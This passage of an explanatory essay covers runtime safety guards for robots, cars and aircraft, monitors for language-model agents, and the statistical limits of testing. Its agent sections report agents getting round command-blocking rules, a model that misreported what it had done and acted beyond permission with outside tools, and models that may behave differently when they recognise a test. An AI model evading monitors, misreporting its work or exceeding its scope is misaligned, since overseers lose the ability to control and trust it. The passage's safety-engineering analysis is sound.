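Some guards avoid abrupt switches by changing the command as little as safety requires. If full speed is too fast, the robot slows slightly instead of braking hard. Hobbs and colleagues say this produces smooth control but requires more computation. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, among the drawbacks of these guards, and favours a plain switch for machines with little computing power.

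A guard also helps when goals change, because its proof does not depend on the untrusted controller's goal. An operator can give the robot a new task, or engineers can replace its planner, without repeating the proof. Premise 3 therefore has little force against a safety limit that a guard enforces, as long as the limit itself does not change.

But a guard of this kind cannot ensure that the robot achieves anything. A monitor can detect an imminent collision, but it cannot determine at any particular moment that a delivery will never happen. If the planner is faulty, the guard may prevent collisions by keeping the robot still all night.

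### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

More formally, let A be the set of allowed states, such as those in which the robot is not touching anything. Let φ(*t*, *x*) be the state the system reaches if it starts at *x* and the trusted controller runs it for *t* seconds. The recoverable set is then

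R = {*x* : φ(*t*, *x*) is in A for every *t* ≥ 0}

A robot that has a guard and starts in R stays in R, as long as the model predicts its movements correctly. In each cycle, either the monitor has confirmed that the proposed command will keep the robot in R, or the trusted controller is in charge and, by definition, keeps it there.

For the hospital robot, R contains the states in which the free space is at least the braking distance from the planner's contract. Suppose that the robot is heading for a closed door at top speed, and its neural network keeps commanding full speed:

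| Free distance now | Free distance after another cycle | Distance needed to stop | Who controls the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.85 m | 0.75 m | Untrusted controller |
| 0.85 m | 0.70 m | 0.75 m | Trusted controller |

The guard brakes when the robot is 0.85 metres from the door, and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of it. If the guard waited until the robot was half a metre away, the robot would hit the door at about 0.87 metres per second. A guard that braked only when it detected a collision would act too late to prevent it.

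Under the contract, engineers had to prove that the planner always left enough space to stop. Here the switch enforces that requirement, so the planner can be any program.

One line of algebra gives the recoverable set for a robot that moves in a straight line. Computing the set in advance for a more complicated machine can run into state explosion. The guard can instead simulate the trusted controller from the predicted state and check that the machine reaches a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. This requires one simulated path per cycle instead of a map of every state. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes less accurate as the path gets longer, and that a simulation that checks only separate moments could miss a collision between them. If the machine's response is uncertain, the guard has to simulate a range of paths.

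Designers can also approximate the recoverable set with a simpler region inside it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* describes guards that use a fixed ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of possible states. Checking whether a state is inside the ellipsoid takes very little computation, but the guard intervenes in many states outside it from which the machine could have recovered.

### From Simplex to shields

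In the 1990s, Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a guard called Simplex for industrial and military control systems. Owners of these systems often kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could be disastrous. Simplex let them try new software while keeping the old version ready as a backup. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

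Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise, so that the secondary controller can always take over.

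Sifakis and Harel distinguish Simplex from runtime assurance because, they say, Simplex puts a system into a fail-safe state and shuts it down. Hobbs and colleagues use "Simplex" more broadly, for any guard that switches between controllers, including one that switches back. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends Simplex to systems with several components. It combines the switch with assume-guarantee contracts, so uncertified controllers can run while the contracts between components still hold.

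Machine learning created a new use for guards. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Without a guard, it may have to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a guard, called a shield, between the learner and its environment, both during training and afterwards. One kind of shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Another lets the learner choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

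They compute the shield by solving a game between the system and its environment. Engineers supply a safety specification in temporal logic and a rough model of what the environment can do. The algorithm removes unsafe states, much as Sifakis's planner does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to a removed state. The solution always includes at least one safe action, so the system doesn't need a separate trusted controller.

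Their main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learner opens and closes the inlet valve, trying to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and out at up to 1 litre a second.

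The resulting game has 602 states, but its solution is easy to check by hand. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before the learner can close it again. From 93 litres, the level could reach 99, which is allowed. From 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield forbids closing it below 4. Between these limits, the learner can do whatever saves energy.

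Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulations of this tank, a robot on a grid, a driverless car and the game Pac-Man. The shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, probably because a learner that never crashes can spend its time on actions worth learning about. All four simulations had simple rules, so they do not show how much a shield would restrict a robot in a crowded corridor.

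Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment the rough model allows. But if the real environment does something the model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a burst pipe that drains 5 litres a second would empty the tank whatever the shield did.

### A safe following distance

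A guard for a driverless car has to know how much space to leave behind the car in front. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, proposed a formula as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

or zero if this is negative. Here

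- *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ is the speed of the car in front
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*₁ is the least braking the rear car will then apply
- *b*₂ is the hardest the car in front might brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the fourth is the braking distance of the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that second, and then brakes at 4. The car in front might brake at 8. The distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

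If the gap becomes shorter than *d*, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at *b*₁ or harder until the gap is at least *d* again. A rear car that starts at a safe distance and follows this rule cannot hit the front car, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *b*₂.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change in the assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
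| The car in front brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 31.5 m |
| The car in front might stop dead, for example by hitting a lorry | 81.5 m |
| The rear car takes 2 seconds to respond | 91 m |
| A wet road halves the braking of both cars | 92 m |

Engineers can measure their own car's response time and brakes, but they have to guess *b*₂, the braking rate of the car in front, because it depends on somebody else's car and driver. If they assume 4 m/s² and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², a car following at 31.5 metres hits it at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h), even though it followed the formula.

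Assuming the worst also reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car is 5 metres long and leaves a gap of 56.5 metres, a lane at 72 km/h carries about 1,170 cars an hour, compared with about 1,970 with gaps of 31.5 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would also keep moving into the longer gap, and the guarded car would have to drop back each time.

RSS deals with this partly by assigning responsibility. A driver who cuts in too closely is to blame for the danger, although the car behind must still restore the gap. Other rules cover the space beside the car, right of way and places with limited visibility. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. If some drivers break the rules, RSS aims to ensure only that the guarded car never causes a collision.

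### A guard that pilots leave switched on

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

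The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in 2014. Auto GCAS compares the path of a recovery manoeuvre with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, who is the untrusted controller in this case.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem surprising:

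1. Do no harm. For example, the guard must not act while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it.
2. Do not interfere. It must not act during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Collision avoidance comes last because pilots switch off a system that annoys them. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Suppose one version prevents 99 per cent of crashes when it is on, but pilots switch it off on 40 per cent of flights. Another prevents only 90 per cent, but pilots leave it on for 98 per cent of flights. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, the first version prevents 59 per cent of them overall and the second 88 per cent.

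To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers in 1995 asked them to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and to pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds as the threshold for the guard to act. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the guard almost never interrupts a pilot who is in control.

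Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low-level flying, which gives them less protection. The recovery is always the same roll and pull, which pilots recognise from their training. Test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98 per cent reliable and because they could switch it off.

By the early 2020s, the US Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. To count a save, investigators must judge that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious, and the data the system records from every recovery helps them judge the other cases. This evidence is unusually good for a safety device, because most leave little trace of the accidents they prevent.

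The right balance depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign that someone is in the way, since passengers can usually take the stairs. The hospital robot is more like the lift, because an unnecessary stop delays it by a few seconds.

### Enforcing rules on language-model agents

Software agents need guards too, and doing nothing is an easy fallback for many of their actions. In 2025 Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun described AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules that a monitor applies to an agent based on a language model. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the monitor could check whether the recipient is on an approved list and ask the user if not. Other responses stop the agent, substitute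 a different action or make the model reconsider.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that run code and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. It also made simulated driverless cars obey the traffic laws in every test. The checks took milliseconds, far less time than a language model needs to choose an action.

People wrote the rules used for those results. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robots, 96 per cent of the actions that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules flagged only 71 per cent of all hazardous actions. No rule covered the other 29 per cent, so even a monitor that enforced the rules perfectly would have let those actions through.

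AgentSpec checks each action just before an agent takes it, which may be too late if earlier actions have already made harm unavoidable. Later in 2025, Wang, Poskitt and others addressed this with Pro2Guard. It learns from records of past runs how likely an agent is to move from one kind of situation to another, and intervenes when the estimated chance of reaching an unsafe one exceeds a threshold. With low thresholds, it intervened early in up to 93.6 per cent of unsafe household tasks. In the driving tests, it predicted every violation and collision, in one case more than 38 seconds ahead.

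Pro2Guard's threshold serves the same purpose as the edge of the recoverable set, but it is based on statistics rather than a proof. The estimates may be wrong for an agent that behaves differently from those in the records, which could happen when developers replace the agent's model, as they often do.

Another approach uses a language model to help check the agent. In 2025, Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li described ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from written policies and tests an agent's actions against them. It detected 90.1 per cent of violations on the researchers' own benchmark. That would be useful against accidental violations, but much less useful against an attacker who can keep trying. If each of ten attempts had an independent 9.9 per cent chance of going undetected, at least one would go undetected about 65 per cent of the time.

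An agent may also get around a rule without breaking it. If a rule blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent can write a short program that deletes them, perhaps just because the first method failed. Rules about effects, such as making the folder read-only, are harder to evade than rules about particular commands. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can never corrupt the simple, trusted part. For a software agent, that means running the monitor where the agent cannot edit it.

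Doing nothing is not always safe either. If a monitor stops an agent that has withdrawn money from one account but not yet paid it into another, the money is missing from both. As with the robot at the lift door, the designers have to identify the tasks that an agent must not leave half finished.

### What the monitor has to know

A guard enforces only the limits that someone has written down, so incomplete specifications weaken it as much as they weaken any other check. But its specification is shorter than one for the whole system. Sifakis and Harel propose monitoring a set of essential properties, and existing tools can generate the monitor automatically if engineers write those properties in temporal logic. The property "always be able to stop before reaching an object" covers a trolley, a child on a ramp and many things nobody thought of, but not a patient who trips over the robot after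 it has stopped in a dark corridor.

The monitor must also perceive the situation correctly. If it uses the same camera as the planner, both will miss the same people. Giving the monitor its own sensor helps. A laser scanner, for example, measures distance and does not need to recognise what is ahead. If the camera missed one person in 100,000 and the scanner missed one in 1,000, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But the misses may not be independent, since a glass door could make both sensors fail at once.

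False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If only one check in a million gives a false alarm, the robot still stops about once every 28 hours.

Engineers can check the guard's inputs for missing signals and impossible readings. Auto GCAS does this because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that a second guard to check the first would itself need checking by a third. The usual answer is to keep the guard simple enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against adding a guard where a simple controller could do the whole job, because a guard adds cost and more parts that can fail.

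### When there is nowhere safe to go

A guard needs a state in which the system can remain safely. The hospital robot can stand still, at least when it is not holding a lift door. An aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in an orbit that avoids its neighbours. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that a driverless car should reach if it cannot continue, and a level 4 car must reach it by itself.

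The least risky state depends on the situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. According to engineers Cruise hired to investigate, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after most minor collisions, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was.

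A guard can avoid being left without a fallback by finding one in advance. In a design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the guard accepts a command only after it has found a safe path from the state the command leads to. If it cannot find a new path in the next cycle, it follows the one it already has. The program that searches for paths can be complicated and unreliable, because a simple monitor checks each path before the guard relies on it. This works as long as the stored path stays safe, but the path can become unsafe if, for example, another vehicle parks on the hard shoulder where a car was going to stop.

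### Paying for caution

Whenever a guard wrongly excludes a state, it restricts the system unnecessarily. If the hospital does not know whether the corridor is wet, the guard must allow for the weaker braking on a wet floor. With one metre free ahead, it then limits the robot to about 1.2 metres per second, even on the many nights when the floor is dry and 1.5 metres per second would be safe.

If the robot measures the floor's grip as it goes, the guard can use the larger recoverable set whenever the measurement allows. The robot can then move faster, but the hospital has to rely on another sensor, which can be wrong. Pilots make a similar choice between the two modes of Auto GCAS, because they know whether the mission justifies a smaller margin.

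### Guards that disagree

A system with several safety limits may need several guards, and guards that are each correct alone can fail together. Suppose one guard brakes the robot to keep it from hitting trolleys in front, and another speeds it up to keep trolleys from hitting it from behind. In a narrow corridor with a trolley at each end, the robot may be in both recoverable sets, since each guard has a manoeuvre that would avoid its own trolley. But the robot cannot brake and speed up at once. The vehicle that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe, which stuttered in a junction, had a similar conflict between its safety system and the limit that protected its steering.

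Engineers can compute one recoverable set for all the limits together. It contains only states from which a single manoeuvre satisfies every limit, but the calculation must include everything the separate guards consider, so state explosion can return. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system for fighter aircraft that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. When it chooses a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft, it rules out any that would hit the ground. They say this integration finds better manoeuvres than separate guards would, but greatly increases cost and development time.

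A simpler alternative is to keep the guards separate and rank them. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, then the next, as a human pilot would. An aircraft about to hit the ground and cross the boundary of its permitted area might pull up first and cross the boundary while doing so. Engineers can verify each guard by itself, but someone has to decide in advance that crossing the boundary is the lesser harm. That decision is easy over an empty desert, but harder if the boundary keeps the aircraft away from a busy airport.

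## How much testing can show

Premise 5 is that testing cannot fill the gap that verification leaves. How true this is depends on how rare failures must be. A feasible trial can show that a hospital robot seldom fails, but not that it fails less than once in 100 million hours, the standard Sifakis sets for safety-critical tasks.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of *r* failures an hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If a system runs for 3/*r* hours without a failure, then either its failure rate is below *r* or it was lucky, with at most a 1 in 20 chance of running that long. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and say they have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*.

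If the hospital robot works every night for a year without a failure, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 122 nights on average. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour with the same confidence takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years for one robot, or 3.4 years for 10,000 robots running day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, or 5.4 years for the 10,000 robots. Robots with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour would have a 5 per cent chance of passing the failure-free test, and robots with a tenth of that rate would still fail it about a quarter of the time.

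In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing to this standard would take more than a million years on one computer, and more than a century on 10,000 at once. They treated the software as a black box that fails at a constant rate, and assumed that the test inputs resemble those in real flights.

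Redundancy does little to shorten the test, because engineers would have to show that the redundant programs fail independently, which takes about as much testing as the original claim. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testing each program separately takes just 30,000 hours, but those tests don't show whether the failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people wrote to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. The robot's camera and laser scanner raise the same problem. 100 robots that each met 200 people a day would have to run for 41 years without a joint miss to confirm directly that both sensors miss the same person only once in 100 million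 encounters.

### Miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matched the human injury rate.

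These figures assume that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later, and that the cars do not change. They are also based on a much lower standard than Sifakis's. At 25 miles an hour, human driving results in about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If a failure means a death, his standard is 27 times stricter than that, and showing that a fleet met it would take 7.5 billion miles. A fleet could therefore be much safer than human drivers long before anyone could show that it met his standard.

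Software updates make the problem worse, because evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. If a company updates 10,000 robots every month, each version runs for about 7.3 million hours in total, enough to support a claim of, at best, one failure in 2.4 million hours. The company can reuse older evidence if it can argue that an update could not have made the robots more dangerous, which is easy for a new ringtone but hard for a retrained image recogniser. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system might eventually assess whether a change has invalidated its earlier verification, though engineers would then have to verify the part that does the assessing. They also point out that collecting enough data from real use means operating an unverified system for a long time.

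### Covering combinations

Testers can learn more from each hour if they choose the situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose that 20 factors affect the robot, such as lighting, floor, load and the number of trolleys, and each has five possible values. There are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations, which is another case of state explosion. But there are only 190 pairs of factors, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 value pairs. Every test sets all 20 factors, so it covers 190 value pairs. In pairwise testing, testers choose a set of tests that together include every value pair. This takes at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen.

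Pairwise testing triggers every fault that depends on one or two factors, such as wheels that slip when the floor is wet and the load is heavy. In 2004 Richard Kuhn and colleagues examined records of faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, between 70 and 97 per cent of the faults depended on at most two factors, and none depended on more than six. However, these were conventional programs, and no comparable evidence shows that faults in neural networks depend on so few factors.

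Fifty tests can easily miss a fault that appears only when the floor is wet, the load is heavy and a trolley is coming out of a doorway. The 20 factors have 142,500 combinations of three values, and 50 tests cover at most 40 per cent of them. Covering every combination of six values would take at least 15,625 tests, which is possible in simulation but slow in a real corridor. Five values may also be too few for a factor such as speed, and the method cannot include a factor that nobody thought to list. It also doesn't measure how often the robot will meet each combination, so passing every test does not give a failure rate.

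### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulators let testers try thousands of situations that would be too dangerous or too rare on a road. A program called an oracle checks each simulated run for rules the car broke. Testers can take situations from recorded traffic, write rules that generate them, or train a model to produce them. They can also search for failures with a program that runs a situation, measures how close the car came to a collision, slightly changes the other vehicles' positions and speeds, and keeps the changes that brought the car closer to a collision.

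A test can be too easy to be informative. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a car that merges into a main road without looking. It travels at the same speed as a car already on that road, and the two can collide only within 5 metres of the merging point, so they collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If the difference is equally likely to be anything up to 100 metres either way, the merging car passes nine tests out of ten.

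Searching for failures can produce tests that no driver could pass. If a simulated car runs a stop sign at the last moment, the collision is not evidence against the autopilot. Li and colleagues found that most methods for generating critical situations ignore what the tested car can physically do and therefore reject autopilots unfairly.

A search can also find failures without showing how common they are. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this by training simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then correcting the results for how rarely real drivers do so. They reported that this could estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary driving. At the upper figure, a test of 3 × 10⁸ hours would take 3,000 hours. But the estimate then depends on the model of how real drivers behave, and a small error in how it represents rare behaviour could affect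 the estimate more than all the simulated crashes.

### Autopilots that pass the harder test

Engineers often test only the worst case instead of every case. If a bridge holds the heaviest permitted lorry, they don't need to test it with lighter ones. Sifakis and his colleagues examined whether this reasoning works for autopilots.

The testers give the car a task such as joining a main road. A second vehicle is approaching on that road with priority, and a third is stopped further ahead. The car may go first if it can reach the merging point before the approaching vehicle does and then stop behind the stationary one. Otherwise it must wait. The testers use the car's acceleration and braking to calculate the shortest distances to the two vehicles at which going first is still safe. The case with both distances at their minimum is the hardest one the car can pass by going first. An autopilot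 that passes it should also pass every case in which the other vehicles are further away. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if it behaves this way.

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) first used this method on four open-source autopilots, Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL. The tests revealed accidents, software failures and traffic violations, many of them in narrow ranges of speed and position that random simulation would probably miss. The 2025 paper adds four end-to-end autopilots and compares all eight on merging, changing lanes and two kinds of junction.

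Five of the eight autopilots were not rational, because they passed a hard case and then crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier one. Apollo did this in 3.9 per cent of its lane-change tests. All four end-to-end autopilots did it in at least one type of situation, at rates from 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of tests. Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7 per cent of merging tests. An earlier experiment found that an autopilot could pass a test and then fail it after the testers rotated the whole scene on the map, which should make no difference to a driver.

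The second part of the study tested whether an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre safely from the beginning can also do so from the middle. At a junction, Carla's autopilot started 11.05 metres from the crossing point at 5 metres per second, with an approaching vehicle 27.6 metres away, and got through safely. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When the testers started a new run from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated less and hit the other vehicle.

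Braking was inconsistent too. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it began at 30 and had slowed to 27.5. A car that always brakes equally hard would need the same distance in both cases. Seven of the eight autopilots failed this braking check, and all eight failed a similar check for acceleration.

A few tests at the edge of what is possible can stand for thousands of easier ones, but only if the autopilot is rational. Otherwise it may pass the hardest test and still fail easier ones, so testers have to sample them all. The consistency failures also make measures of coverage unreliable, because a successful run no longer counts as a test of the states it passed through.

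These were research autopilots in a simulator, so the results may not apply to commercial cars. The testers deliberately chose cases near the limit, so the percentages are not accident rates. Sifakis is also testing his own argument. Autoware, Carla and LGSVL had no failures of the first kind, and LGSVL braked consistently, so the results do not show that every autopilot must behave like this. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design autopilots to be rational and consistent from the start, though they find it hard to see how anyone could ensure this for an end-to-end system.

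### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo has by now driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Its Waymo safety page counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company did the analysis itself. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

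| Crash type | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | About 435 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | About 58 | About 3 |

The counts follow from the percentages and the number of crashes Waymo says it avoided. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also reports that injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 per cent lower.

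The human figures come from police reports. Because people do not report every minor crash, Waymo adjusts the human injury figures by 32 per cent, so the size of the reduction depends partly on that estimate. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the comparison adjusts for location and type of road and leaves out motorways, but cannot adjust for some factors, such as the time of day. It also covers places where snow is rare.

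In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a separate study comparing 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to the company's own figure, but its overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. The study supports Waymo's method more than its latest numbers, which cover five times the distance.

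Critics object to the comparison with the average driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking. A comparison with sober drivers in new cars would probably show a smaller benefit. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University adds that totals can hide unusual failures and traffic jams. For example, cars that blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut do not appear in an injury count if they hit no one.

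Even so, the evidence on injuries is strong. If about three serious crashes happened where human drivers would have had 58, chance alone could hardly explain the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs up to about nine, which would still be a reduction of 85 per cent. This evidence didn't require a proof about the whole car, and for someone choosing between a Waymo taxi and an average driver on the same streets, it is better than a proof about a simplified model.

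The record is still too short to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper's report on federal crash records, mentions one death in the year to May 2026, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. If that was the only death in the whole record, a fleet of average human drivers would still have had about a one in five chance of one death or none. With one death, it would take about 435 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars' death rate is lower.

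The evidence also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle roadworks, and no number of miles on city streets could have shown that they were ready for roadworks on motorways. The record goes back to 2019 and combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the newest version than its length suggests.

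Premise 5 is therefore right about failure rates of 10⁻⁸ per hour. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 11 million hours, and the fleet would need nearly 40 more years at its recent pace to reach 300 million hours. The premise is much weaker if the standard is being clearly safer than a human driver, because testing has already provided good evidence of that for injuries.

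### Long tasks and small errors

Software agents can attempt many more test tasks in a day than a car can, but their errors accumulate within each task. As with the database queries, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete only about 35 per cent of ten-step tasks, if the errors are independent. To complete 100-step tasks nine times out of ten, it would need to get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time.

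Errors are rarely independent. Suppose two agents each get 90 per cent of steps right on a set of ten-step tasks. The first misunderstands one task in ten and gets every step of it wrong, but completes all the others. The second makes one error in every task and completes none. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it, or build on the mistake and make more. Testing single steps therefore cannot show how often an agent will complete a long task.

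METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests whole tasks instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By May it had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

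METR reported in March that its modelling assumptions had raised recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are not long enough. The horizon is also the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, a success rate far below what most employers would accept. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, it would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. METR's original 2025 study found that reliability fell faster than this on short tasks. Its 80 per cent horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent ones, while a constant chance of failure would make them about a third as long.

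A time horizon also measures only whether the agent finished the task, and an agent may finish it by doing something it wasn't permitted to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks that behaved in ways pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

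Tests before release worked better in September, when OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further.

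The tests found a violation, which is what testing does best. A clean result would have shown much less. If a model stays within its authorised scope in 300 test runs, the rule of three shows only that it exceeds its scope in less than 1 per cent of runs. For a model run a million times a day, that allows up to 10,000 violations a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

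### Safety cases

No single test, proof or monitor is enough to show that a complicated system is safe, so engineers in several industries combine them in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

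A safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. For the hospital robot, the overall claim might be that it is safe enough to carry medicine along a closed corridor at night:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always leaves enough room to stop | A proof about the planner and the brakes | A wet floor |
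| The scanner misses fewer than one person in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters without a miss | A glass door that was not in the trial |
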